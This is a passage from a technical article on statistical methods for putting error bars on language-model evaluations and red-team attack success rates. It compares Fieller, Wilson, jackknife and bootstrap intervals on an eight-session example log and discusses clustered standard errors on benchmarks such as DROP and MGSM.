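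t(θ) = (ȳ − θx̄) / √[(s_y² − 2θs_xy + θ²s_x²)/G].

For θ = 0.20, the mean residual is 2.5 − 0.20 × 25 = −2.5 and its standard error is 0.845, so t is −2.96. This is beyond 2.365, and the test rejects 0.20. For θ = 0.02, the mean residual is 2.0 and its standard error is 0.939, so t is 2.13 and 0.02 stays in. To find the exact limits, set t(θ)² equal to 2.365² and put in the log's variances:

(2.5 − 25θ)² = 2.365² × (8 − 51.4θ + 200θ²)/8

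485θ² − 89.1θ + 0.659 = 0.

The roots are 0.008 and 0.176. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) proves that the coverage is exactly 95% when the two variables are jointly normal. Query and success counts are not jointly normal, so this method is approximate here too.

Fieller's interval is lower than the jackknife's because its standard error changes with the candidate rate θ. The residual variance is 4.9 at θ = 0.10 but 7.6 near the lower limit, where session F's nine successes are far from what the candidate rate predicts. This larger variance makes low rates harder to reject. The log scale extends the interval upward instead, and eight sessions are too few to tell which shape is right.

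The method can also produce an unbounded interval. The limits are finite only if the mean denominator is more than 2.365 standard errors from zero. For success per query, the denominator is the mean session length, 25, which has a standard error of √(200/8) = 5, so it is five standard errors from zero. For queries per success, the denominator is the mean number of successes, 2.5, which has a standard error of √(8/8) = 1. It is 2.5 standard errors from zero, barely above the threshold, so the interval is wide, from 5.7 to about 130 queries per success.

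At 98% confidence the multiplier rises to 3.0 and the interval becomes "at least 5 queries per success", with no upper limit. (The algebra also admits some negative values, which are impossible for a ratio of counts.) The lower limit for the success rate is now below zero, so the data can't rule out a success rate arbitrarily close to zero, or an arbitrarily large number of queries per success. A method that gave a finite upper limit would hide this from a team reporting how many queries an attack takes.

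Von Luxburg and Franz cite proofs that if a method always gives finite confidence limits for a ratio, its coverage can be far below the nominal level. The problem arises when the true mean of the denominator may be close to zero. It matters for queries, dollars or hours per success, but much less for success per query, because every session contains at least one query.

They also examine the shortcut of computing separate intervals for the numerator and denominator and dividing one by the other. This is safe if each interval has 97.5% confidence, but the result can be much wider than necessary. For this log, it runs from slightly below zero to 0.49, because the method ignores the fact that longer sessions tend to have more successes.

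### Intervals from an effective sample size

Another approach keeps the binomial formula but adjusts the number of queries. The delta method's variance estimate for this log matches the variance expected from about 93 independent queries, so the analyst uses 93 as the number of queries in the formula.

The textbook interval for a proportion, called the Wald interval, uses the standard error at the estimated rate. With 93 queries it gives 0.039 to 0.161. Wilson's interval, published in 1927, uses the standard error at each candidate rate p, much as Fieller's does, and keeps every p that satisfies

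(0.10 − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p)/93.

The interval runs from 0.054 to 0.178. It lies higher than the Wald interval because a binomial standard error grows as the rate rises towards one half, which makes higher candidate rates harder to reject. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes the midpoint as the success rate after adding about four imaginary observations, half of them successes.

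Wilson's interval also keeps a sensible width when all trials fail or all succeed, whereas the Wald interval shrinks to a point. Such uniform results are very common in agent evaluations with three runs per task. In a simulation of that setting in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), Wald intervals covered the true rate only 25% of the time.

Wilson's formula does not by itself correct for dependence between trials. On the raw 200 queries it gives an interval of 0.066 to 0.149, hardly wider than the naive one. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), an audit of AI shopping advice, had 750 runs per condition on 50 prompts. It reports Wilson intervals as description but bases its comparisons between conditions on intervals clustered by prompt, which are clearly wider.

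When the cluster labels are lost, a reasonable fallback is to use the number of clusters as the sample size, which treats all the answers in a cluster as copies of one another. For some results in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), only an overall rate survived from 670 generations on 52 prompts, so the paper uses 52 as the sample size in Wilson's formula. The same method applied to this log, with eight in place of 93, gives an interval of 0.015 to 0.444. A team that still has the labels can calculate a much better interval.

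The interval based on 93 queries has a weakness of its own: 93 is an estimate from eight sessions, and the multiplier of 1.96 ignores that. Survey statisticians shrink the effective sample size to compensate:

n* = 93 × (1.96/2.365)² ≈ 64.

Wilson's interval with 64 queries is 0.048 to 0.198.

Korn and Graubard (1998) proposed putting a reduced sample size like this into the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Its lower limit is the rate at which a result at least as high as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which a result at least as low would have a probability of 2.5%. The log is equivalent to 6.4 successes in 64 queries. Software computes the limits from the beta distribution, which accepts fractional successes. The Korn–Graubard interval is 0.039 to 0.201. It is wider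 than Wilson's because the exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage for true binomial data and usually exceeds it. That guarantee does not fully hold when the sample size is estimated.

*National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) uses this method in its rules for which percentages from complex surveys the US agency may publish. The agency suppresses a percentage if the effective sample size is under 30 or the interval is at least 30 percentage points wide. For widths between 5 and 30 points, it also suppresses any percentage whose interval is wider than 130% of the estimate. This log's interval is about 16 points wide, or roughly 160% of the estimate, so the 10% success rate would be suppressed. Even with a narrower interval, the rate would need a statistician's review because the log has fewer than 8 degrees of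 freedom, and below 8 the variance estimate has a relative standard error of more than 50%.

### The cluster bootstrap

The bootstrap imitates a repeat of the study by drawing new samples from the data. In a cluster bootstrap the analyst draws whole sessions:

1. Draw eight sessions at random from the eight in the log, putting each one back before the next draw. One such draw is A, C, C, D, F, F, G, H.
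2. Add up the queries and successes, counting repeated sessions each time they appear, and recompute the ratio. This draw has 30 successes in 240 queries, or 0.125.
3. Repeat many times. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use.

The standard deviation of the resulting ratios is the bootstrap standard error. The simplest interval, the percentile interval, runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the ratios. For this log it is about 0.046 to 0.157.

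The percentile bootstrap interval is the narrowest of the intervals that account for sessions, but only because it is about a fifth too short. Bootstrap resampling understates the standard error of a mean of eight units by a factor of √(7/8), or 0.94, and the percentile interval effectively uses a multiplier of 1.96 where the t interval uses 2.365. Hesterberg remarks that people use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones, which he calls backward. His "expanded" percentile interval compensates by using more extreme percentiles, about the 0.6th and 99.4th for eight units, which gives an interval of 0.036 to 0.173.

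Changing the percentiles cannot make up for having only eight sessions. Eight sessions allow only 6,435 distinct resamples, and about a third of random resamples leave out session F. If there is only one session, or if all sessions have identical results, every resample gives the same ratio and the interval shrinks to a point. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents that bootstraps its attack success rate by test case, warns that such an interval is not evidence of zero uncertainty.

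The studentized bootstrap, or bootstrap t, bootstraps the t statistic instead of the ratio. For each resample, the analyst computes t* = (R* − R)/SE*, where R* and SE* are that resample's ratio and standard error. The percentiles of t* then replace the ±2.365 from the t table, with the upper percentile setting the lower limit and vice versa. In Hesterberg's simulations of means, this interval was the most accurate of those he compared, because it estimates the skewness of t from the data.

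With eight sessions, however, SE* can come close to zero. A resample with two copies each of B, C, E and G has a ratio of 0.036 and a delta-method standard error of only 0.0066, so its t* is −9.7. If a value like that set the 2.5% point, the upper limit would be 0.10 + 9.7 × 0.0312, or about 0.40. About 2.3% of resamples contain none of D, F and H, the only sessions with above-average rates. The upper limit depends on the lowest 2.5% of t* values, so such resamples can affect it.

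The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval again uses the resampled ratios, but with shifted percentiles. One adjustment depends on how many of the ratios fall below the original estimate. Over all possible draws from this log, 48.3% fall below 0.10 and 6.7% equal it exactly, so this adjustment is tiny. The other depends on the skewness of the sessions' influence on the rate, which is positive because session F pulls the rate up much further than any other session moves it. Together, the adjustments replace the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with about the 4.4th and 98.8th, giving an interval of 0.050 to 0.166. BCa moves the interval to the right, which is appropriate for this skew, but does not correct for the interval being too short.

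Another option from econometrics combines resampling with Fieller's approach of testing each candidate rate. MacKinnon and colleagues tentatively recommend inverting a bootstrap test, which means generating artificial data in which a candidate rate is true, keeping that rate if the real result is not unusual by comparison, and repeating this for each candidate. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) also says this should perform better than the t interval and the studentized bootstrap, though both are easier to compute.

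A simple related method can be computed exactly for this log. For each θ, it flips the signs of the eight residuals y − θx in all 256 possible ways, and keeps θ if more than 5% of the patterns give a total at least as far from zero as the real one. The resulting interval is 0.033 to 0.186. The method doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it assumes that residuals are as likely to fall a given distance above zero as below it, which is doubtful for sessions as skewed as these.

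### Choosing a method and reporting it

| Method | 95% interval | What makes it different |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial (Wald), 200 queries | 0.058 to 0.142 | Ignores sessions |
| Session jackknife with t | 0.020 to 0.180 | Symmetric; allows for only eight sessions |
| The same on a log scale | 0.045 to 0.222 | Cannot go below zero; reaches further up |
| Fieller | 0.008 to 0.176 | Recomputes the variance at each candidate rate |
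| Wilson, 93 effective queries | 0.054 to 0.178 | Treats the effective sample size as known |
| Wilson, 64 effective queries | 0.048 to 0.198 | Also allows for only eight sessions |
| Korn–Graubard | 0.039 to 0.201 | Exact binomial limits; tends to be cautious |
| Cluster bootstrap, percentile | 0.046 to 0.157 | Too short with few sessions |
| Cluster bootstrap, expanded | 0.036 to 0.173 | Corrects most of that shortness |
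| Cluster bootstrap, BCa | 0.050 to 0.166 | Corrects for skewness, not shortness |
| Sign-flipping test | 0.033 to 0.186 | Needs symmetric residuals, not normal ones |

The intervals that account for sessions have upper limits ranging from 0.157 to 0.222, all above the naive 0.142. The differences between them shrink as the number of sessions grows. *Statistical Inference with Win Statistics in Cluster-Randomized Trials with Hierarchical Composite Outcomes* (Fang, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared six tests for medical trials and likewise found that the choice of test mattered with 20 clusters but hardly at all with 100.

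If queries are independent, Wilson's interval on the raw counts is enough. For clustered queries with a moderate success rate, the cluster jackknife with t is a good default because it is simple and accounts for the number of clusters. When the rate is close to 0 or 1, the Korn–Graubard interval or Wilson's with the reduced sample size is safer, since neither can go below 0 or above 1. SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* offers both. For cost or queries per success, Fieller's method is the one that shows when there is no upper limit.

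The cluster bootstrap is most useful for statistics that have no convenient formula, such as the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision and recall, but it needs many clusters. For smaller samples, Anglin suggests adding an imaginary person with one success and one failure before resampling, which stops the interval from collapsing when nearly every result is the same. For the eight-session log, the jackknife with t or the Korn–Graubard interval would be a good choice, provided the team picks one before seeing which looks better, but none of the bootstrap intervals would be.

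The label on an error bar has to let a reader tell these methods apart. Arawjo quotes an Anthropic caption that says its error bars came from "bootstrap sampling within problems". The caption doesn't specify whether the bars show standard errors or confidence intervals, or at what level. A report should give the counts, the unit the analyst left out or resampled, the number of those units, the method and the confidence level. For this log, the following label is enough: "20 successes in 200 queries, or 0.10 per query (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.18; jackknife over eight sessions, one person each, t with 7 degrees of freedom)."

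## Simulated benchmarks: how often the intervals contain the true rate

Nobody knows the true success rate behind the eight-session log, so we can't check which of the log's intervals contain it. In a simulation, the analyst chooses the true rate, generates many artificial datasets from it, computes an interval from each, and counts how many intervals contain the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran such simulations for small language-model benchmarks in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The central limit theorem (CLT) says that the mean of many independent observations is approximately normal, which justifies the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

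### Independent questions

The first experiment drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate, it generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds gave coverage figures with standard errors of about 0.1 percentage points or less.

With 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Coverage for the percentile bootstrap was also below 95%, and both methods did worse with fewer questions. Coverage for the Wilson interval stayed close to 95% even in small datasets, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

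Most of the shortfall in coverage at 100 questions comes from datasets in which every outcome is the same. If true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every number of successes from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so about 2% of datasets contain only successes or only failures. In those datasets the normal interval has zero width and never contains the true rate. The same happens in 6% of datasets with 30 questions, 18% with 10 and half of those with 3, so no change to the multiplier could raise coverage above 50% with 3 questions.

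Many attack success rates are near 0 or 1, where the normal interval performs worse than its average over all rates suggests. Anglin simulated a fixed true rate of 0.95, which is equivalent to a rate of 0.05 with successes and failures swapped. The normal interval and the percentile bootstrap each contained the true rate only 66% of the time with 20 observations, and about 40% of the time with 10.

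The other method that did well was Bayesian. It starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each rate is before seeing any data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. With a uniform prior and s successes in N questions, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + N − s. The middle 95% of that distribution is a 95% credible interval. The interval always has some width, because the uniform prior acts like one extra success and one extra failure.

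### The beta-binomial model for clustered questions

Bowyer and colleagues then simulated questions in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. Their model generates a dataset in four steps:

1. Draw the overall rate θ evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Draw a concentration d from a gamma distribution with both parameters equal to 1. A large d makes clusters alike, and a small d makes them differ.
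3. For each cluster, draw its own rate from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ). The mean is θ and the variance is θ(1 − θ)/(d + 1).
4. Draw each outcome in the cluster independently at that cluster's rate.

The intracluster correlation is therefore ρ = 1/(d + 1). Nobody observes the clusters' own rates, but averaging over all their possible values gives the probability of y successes in a cluster of x questions:

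P(y) = C(x, y) × B(y + dθ, x − y + d(1 − θ)) / B(dθ, d(1 − θ)),

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose which y questions succeed and B is the beta function. This is the beta-binomial distribution. It gives extreme results more probability than the binomial does. Session B in the log had no successes in 20 queries. At a true rate of 0.10, independent queries would produce that result 12% of the time. The beta-binomial gives it a probability of 31% at d = 10 (ρ = 0.09) and 69% at d = 1 (ρ = 0.5).

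The published code estimates θ by importance sampling. It draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior and weights each pair by the probability of the observed data given that pair, which is the product of the beta-binomial probabilities of all the clusters. It then resamples the values of θ in proportion to those weights and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval. The slowest of the Bayesian calculations took about a fifth of a second.

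Only this model had the right coverage at every sample size. Intervals that ignored the clusters contained the true rate too rarely, as expected. Intervals from clustered standard errors, which treat whole clusters as the units, also contained it too rarely. A sample of ten questions can contain only a handful of clusters, too few to estimate how much clusters vary.

### A ratio metric: the F1 score

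The F1 score is a ratio in which both top and bottom are random:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Bowyer and colleagues drew the probabilities of these three outcomes and of true negatives from an even distribution over all possible combinations. Their Bayesian method adds one to each of the four observed counts, draws 2,000 sets of probabilities from the resulting posterior (a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta to several categories), and computes F1 for each. Those intervals had close to the nominal coverage. Bootstrap intervals systematically fell short, and the paper also rates the delta method as unreliable in small samples.

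Anglin tested F1 with fixed true precision and recall and with 10% of the texts positive. With 30 to 100 texts, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage. Adding one imaginary observation to each of the four categories before resampling raised coverage to about 95% or more in almost every case. These pseudo-counts match what the Bayesian method adds. The result is independent support for adding them, because Anglin didn't draw the true values from a prior.

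### The Bayesian method had an advantage

In the main experiments by Bowyer and colleagues, the Bayesian method used the same model and prior that generated the data, so its average coverage must be 95% at any sample size. Because the model and prior match, the true rates behind all simulated datasets identical to a given one follow the posterior distribution, and 95% of them lie inside the credible interval. This holds for every possible dataset, so it also holds for the average over all of them.

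The experiments are therefore good evidence that normal and bootstrap intervals fail in small samples, but much weaker evidence that the Bayesian intervals would work on a real benchmark, where nobody knows the data-generating process.

The stated reason for using even priors is to let the data, rather than strong beliefs about a model, determine the error bars. Further simulations tested what happens when the prior is wrong. The analysis kept the even prior, but the true rates were drawn from distributions concentrated near 0.17, 0.5 or 0.83, or, in other runs, fixed at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. For independent questions, the mismatch made the Bayesian intervals too wide in small samples, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the sample grew. For clustered questions, coverage stayed close to ideal.

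These checks address the objection for θ but not for d. In the clustered tests, d always came from the distribution that the analysis assumed, and the clusters' rates always followed a beta distribution. The assumed distribution for d implies very strong correlation, with a median ρ of 0.59 and only about a 1 in 8,000 chance that ρ is below 0.1.

With θ fixed at 0.10, the results in the eight-session log are about 1,800 times as probable at d = 10 as at d = 1, so the data strongly favour the weaker correlation. But the prior density is about 8,100 times as high at d = 1, so the posterior favours the stronger correlation. The interval will probably be too wide as a result, which is the safer kind of error. With many sessions, computation would also be a problem, because only about one of the 10,000 draws would have ρ below 0.1. Drawing ρ uniformly between 0 and 1 and setting d = (1 − ρ)/ρ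 would put a tenth of the draws there.

The model also estimates a different quantity from the ratio of totals. θ is the average of the clusters' rates, weighted equally. If session length is related to success, the model does not estimate success per query.

### Frequentist intervals for clustered data

The survey methods in the previous section are designed for such clustered data and need only a few lines of code. Bowyer and colleagues overlook them when they write that, to their knowledge, no frequentist method designed for such data is readily available. (Frequentist methods, such as confidence intervals, don't use a prior.)

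Anglin's simulations suggest that these methods work well. Each of 2,000 simulated people had a personal rate drawn from a beta distribution with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1, which makes ρ about 0.11. Each study sampled between 5 and 50 of these people, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts per person. Intervals that treated 30 texts per person as independent covered the true rate only about 65% of the time. The table gives coverage for 20 people with about 30 texts each. Agresti–Coull is a simplified version of Wilson's interval that adds two successes and two failures before applying the normal formula.

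| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Agresti–Coull, effective sample size | 93.0% |
| The same, also adjusted for the number of people | 94.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap with pseudo-counts | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap with pseudo-counts | 94.7% |

The second adjustment reduced the log's effective sample size from 93 queries to 64. Wilson's interval with both adjustments was also approximately accurate for samples of 5 to 50 people. These results don't depend on matching a prior, and they come from a moderate correlation that almost never came up in the Bayesian experiment, but they cover only one true rate and one correlation.

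### Cluster and hierarchical bootstraps

The hierarchical bootstrap adds a second stage to the cluster bootstrap. After drawing whole people, it redraws texts with replacement within each of them.

The second stage looks more faithful to the way the data arose, but it counts some of the noise twice. Suppose G people contribute m texts each. Let τ² be the variance between people's true rates and w the variance of a single text's outcome around its author's rate. The true variance of the overall rate is

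(τ² + w/m)/G.

Each person's observed rate already includes the within-person noise, w/m, so resampling whole people reproduces both variance terms, apart from a factor of (G − 1)/G. Resampling the texts as well adds nearly another w/(mG).

In Anglin's simulations, τ² is 0.01 and w is 0.08. With 20 people and 30 texts each, the hierarchical bootstrap's second stage raises the variance by about 21%. A percentile interval from 20 people needs about 20% more variance to match a t interval, so the excess variance and this shortfall nearly cancel. With 3 texts each, the second stage adds about 51%, which explains why the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were too wide there. With 300 texts each, it would add only about 3%, leaving the interval nearly as short as the cluster bootstrap's. For the eight-session log, the second stage would raise the standard error from about 0.029 to 0.036, compared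 with 0.034 for the jackknife.

Anglin therefore recommends the cluster bootstrap with pseudo-counts when people contribute about three texts each. When they contribute more, Anglin recommends an adjusted Wilson or Agresti–Coull interval where possible, and the hierarchical bootstrap with pseudo-counts for metrics such as F1. The cancellation described above is not reliable for red teams with very long sessions or very many people, so the adjusted intervals are the better choice for them.

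Without pseudo-counts, the cluster bootstrap's intervals contained the true rate less than 95% of the time in every simulation with 30 texts per person, and less than 90% of the time when there were fewer than 20 people. Adding an imaginary person, the clustered version of a pseudo-count, helps most when real people contribute little data. With 20 people and 30 texts each, the imaginary person adds only two observations to 600, so it does little to make up for having few people.

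Adding more pseudo-counts can make coverage worse. In Anglin's tests on independent data, adding two successes and two failures instead of one of each sometimes reduced coverage to 25% when the true rate was 0.9 or more and there were fewer than 50 observations. The imaginary failures had pulled the whole interval below the true rate. For a red team with a very low success rate, the risk would be an interval that is too high, since one imaginary success can outweigh the real ones.

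### Coverage by number of clusters

In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) tested larger numbers of clusters. They used the sandwich variance estimator. For a simple success rate, this is the delta method applied to whole clusters, without the small G/(G − 1) correction. They simulated 2,000 studies in each setting, with 100 to 300 observations per cluster and strong correlation between all observations in a cluster. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for two ratio metrics when some classes were more common than others. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases the classifier detects, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class.

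| Clusters | Sensitivity, sandwich | Sensitivity, clusters ignored | Macro-F1, sandwich | Macro-F1, clusters ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92.3% | 32.9% | 91.2% | 36.1% |
| 100 | 94.1% | 31.8% | 93.1% | 39.2% |
| 200 | 94.4% | 32.0% | 93.7% | 37.7% |

With more clusters, the coverage of the sandwich intervals moved closer to 95%, but the coverage of the intervals that ignored clustering did not improve. Both standard errors shrink as the study grows, so the one that ignores clustering remains too small by the same factor. Coverage also depended on the pattern of correlation. When correlation faded with the distance between observations, the intervals that ignored clustering still had about 88% coverage for sensitivity.

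Hong and colleagues also applied the method to smartphone movement data from 25 people to test whether a classifier's macro-F1 score exceeded 0.755. The estimate was 0.774, with a clustered standard error of 0.020 and a p-value of 0.18, so there was insufficient evidence that the score exceeded 0.755. Treating the observations as independent gave a standard error of 0.004 and a p-value below 0.001, so the classifier would have passed the test.

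### Why few clusters make the error bars too short

Part of the problem is that each cluster pulls the overall rate towards its own. Session F in the log has a residual of 4, but it helped to raise the overall rate used to calculate that residual. At the rate of the other seven sessions, session F would have had 3.67 successes, and it had 9, which is 5.33 more. Including session F in the overall rate therefore shrinks its residual by a quarter, which is its share of the queries. In general, if a cluster has a share h of the queries, its residual is 1 − h times the difference between its successes and the number expected at the other clusters' combined rate.

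With equal clusters, multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1) corrects this shrinkage on average. The estimate is still noisy, and its distribution is skewed: with eight equal clusters and normal data, it falls below the true variance about 57% of the time. An interval that uses 1.96 as its multiplier then has the following coverage:

| Equal clusters | Coverage with 1.96 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 88% |
| 8 | 91% |
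| 20 | 93.5% |
| 50 | 94.4% |

The t multiplier restores coverage to exactly 95% in this idealized case. It does not fully restore it when successes are rare, because of the skewness discussed in the previous section.

### Why "at least 50 clusters" is not enough

The usual correction assumes that every cluster's residual shrinks by the same small proportion. If one cluster is much larger than the rest, its residual shrinks far more, and that cluster also contributes most to the true variance.

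The next table shows this effect for a study with 50 sessions, giving the average variance estimate as a percentage of the true variance. One session has the stated share of the queries, and the other 49 split the rest equally. The calculation treats session lengths as fixed and assumes sessions are long enough for differences between people to dominate.

| Largest session's share | Delta method | Cluster jackknife |
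|---|---|---|
| 2% (all equal) | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 76% | 101% |
| 50% | 28% | 100% |

In the last row, the delta method's standard error is about half what it should be, even though the study has 50 sessions. Adding more small sessions would hardly help while one session still had half the queries. The rule of 50 suits clusters like those in the simulations by Hong and colleagues, where the largest could be at most three times as long as the smallest. When sizes differ more, a quick warning sign is that the largest cluster has a high share of the queries.

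The jackknife does better because it compares each session with a rate computed from the others, which undoes the shrinkage. The jackknife estimate is right on average but imprecise. In the last row, about 98% of it comes from a single squared deviation, so it would vary from one study to the next much more than a t distribution with 49 degrees of freedom assumes.

### When the jackknife overestimates

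Sometimes the jackknife errs in the other direction. *Variance Inference Beyond the Sandwich for Estimators with Second-Order Remainders* (Li and Wu, 2026) simulates medical trials in which clusters of people start a treatment at different times. Its estimator uses several fitted models to adjust the treatment effect for other variables and missing data.

In one setting, the models adjusted each cluster's predictions using that cluster's own data. The jackknife variance averaged 1.23 times the true variance with 10 clusters, 1.15 times with 30 and 1.05 times with 100, so the standard error was about 11% too large with 10 clusters and 2% too large with 100. The sandwich variance was only about a fifth of the true value at all three cluster counts, because the models had already fitted much of the variation between clusters that the formula is meant to measure. The sandwich intervals covered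 the true effect 59% to 65% of the time.

In another setting, Li and Wu gave the models large numbers of irrelevant variables. The jackknife then overestimated the variance by a factor of 6 with 10 clusters and a factor of 31 with 30 clusters. The sandwich overestimated it by a factor of 43 with 10 clusters. This problem should not affect a team that divides total successes by total queries, since that calculation uses no fitted models. A team that adjusts its success rate for many features of the prompts or attackers should first simulate data resembling its own and check that the jackknife gives roughly the right variance.

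## Benchmark questions that share a passage or a test case

Benchmarks often have hundreds of clusters, so the small-sample problems of the eight-session log mostly disappear. The main risk is that the analyst ignores the clusters. A reading-comprehension test may ask sixteen questions about one passage, and a security benchmark may build several queries from one test case. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought the social sciences' standard correction for clustering to language-model evaluation, and much current practice follows its formulas.

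Miller wants to estimate generalized accuracy, so he treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a larger population. If the questions come in groups, the groups are the units sampled at random.

### The clustered standard error

Let s̄ be a model's mean score on n questions. Each question has a residual, which is its own score minus s̄. If passages are independent of one another, the variance of the total score is the sum of the variances of the passage totals. Miller's formula estimates each passage's part by adding up the residuals within the passage and squaring the result:

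Var(s̄) ≈ (1/n²) × Σ (sum of the residuals in one passage)²,

where Σ runs over passages. Squaring a sum produces two kinds of terms. Each residual appears squared, and each pair of questions from the same passage contributes a product. The squared terms alone give the naive variance. The products add to it when questions about the same passage tend to turn out alike, and they average zero when the questions are unrelated.

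In the eight-session log, the 20 successes have residuals of 0.9 and the 180 failures have residuals of −0.1. The squared residuals sum to 18, so the naive standard error is √18/200 = 0.0212. Adding the residuals within each session, squaring those totals and summing them gives 34, so the clustered standard error is √34/200 = 0.0292. The additional 16 comes from pairs of trials in the same session.

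The overall score, which Miller describes as a mean, is a ratio estimator whenever passages have different numbers of questions. For a passage with x questions and y points, the residuals sum to y − s̄x, the same residual as in the log. Miller's formula is therefore the delta-method variance without the small-sample factor G/(G − 1). Including that factor raises the log's standard error to the 0.0312 given earlier, but with 588 passages it changes the standard error by less than 0.1%.

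### Three benchmarks

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text. MGSM has 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages. The last three columns follow from his figures. The design effect is the square of the ratio, and the implied correlation is the value of ρ for which the design effect equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the mean cluster size.

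| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ naive standard error | Design effect | Effective sample size | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,900 | 0.09 |

RACE-H has just over a third as many questions as DROP but nearly three times the effective sample size. The 95% interval on DROP extends 2.6 points either side of the score, compared with 0.9 under the naive formula. Miller concludes that the reading-comprehension intervals in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models were probably too narrow because they did not account for shared passages.

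The benchmarks' design effects differ because their clusters differ in size and in how alike the outcomes within a cluster are. DROP has about 16 questions per passage, MGSM has 10 versions of each question, and RACE-H has between 3 and 4 questions per passage. RACE-H's within-cluster correlation is 0.09, and swapping it with DROP's would give DROP a design effect of about 2.4 and RACE-H one of 2.3.

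MGSM has a surprisingly low correlation compared with DROP, since each of its clusters contains ten versions of the same problem. This may be because a model can solve a problem in one language and fail in another, or make an arithmetic slip in only some versions. The DROP figure is also probably somewhat too high, because when clusters vary in size, the m in the formula should be the size of the cluster that the average question belongs to, which is larger than the average cluster. In the eight-session log, for example, the average session has 25 queries, but the average query belongs to a session of 32.

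The correlation depends on the model and the metric as well as on the questions, so evaluators cannot apply Miller's figures to another study. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models 120 questions five times each to see how often they recommend a particular estate agent, insurance broker or car dealer by name. With 20 responses to each question and a correlation of 0.258, the design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 responses were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *DMV-Bench* (2026), a test of visual memory in AI agents, groups its questions into long chains. For one agent, the naive interval was 35.2% to 36.4%, while resampling whole chains gave 31.3% to 39.4%. The second interval is almost seven times as wide, which implies a design effect of roughly 45.

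### Two models on the same questions

Sharing questions across models has the opposite effect. If models A and B answer the same n independent questions, the variance of the difference between their mean scores is

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)]/n.

An analyst would use only the first two terms if the models had answered separate sets of questions. The covariance is positive when the same questions are hard for both models. An unusually hard draw of questions then lowers both scores, and much of that drop cancels in the difference. To account for the covariance, the analyst subtracts B's score from A's on each question and computes an ordinary standard error from the n differences.

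If two models' scores have equal variance and correlation r, pairing reduces the variance of their difference by a fraction r. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks, so pairing should reduce the standard error of a difference by 16% to 45%. In his worked example, Miller assumes r = 0.5 and states that the variance falls by a third, but his formula gives a half. The same error affects his sample-size example, where he calculates that 969 questions are needed to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time. The correct number is about 730.

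Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the paired variance of a difference is about equal to the variance of one model's score, which is half the unpaired variance. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, an unpaired test can detect a difference of about 11 points between two models with scores near 50%, while a paired test can detect a difference of about 8 points. Wang also points out that leaderboard error bars can't work for every comparison, because the noise in a difference depends on how similar the two models are.

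Pairing does not remove the need to cluster. Some passages may suit one model better than the other, and the differences will then be correlated within passages. Applying the clustered formula to the differences accounts for this correlation. Miller illustrates this with two fictional models that score 75.3% and 78.0% on MGSM. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent and the models as unpaired gives a 95% interval of −5.0 to −0.4 points for the difference, so the second model appears to be better. Clustering by original question and pairing the models gives −6.1 to +0.7, so the evidence is inconclusive. The interval is wider because clustering widens it more than pairing narrows it.

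### The ratio of two attack rates

Safety teams often want a relative rate, such as a new model's attack success rate divided by its predecessor's. They can't average question-by-question ratios, because many of the denominators would be zero. The cluster jackknife avoids this problem by recomputing the overall ratio with one cluster at a time left out of both models' results.

In the invented example below, a team sends the same 80 prompts to an old model and a new one. The prompts form eight families of ten, each made up of variations on one idea.

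| Prompt family | Successes, old model | Successes, new model | Ratio without this family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 10/22 = 0.455 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 14/24 = 0.583 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 11/25 = 0.440 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 13/26 = 0.500 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 15/27 = 0.556 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 13/28 = 0.464 |
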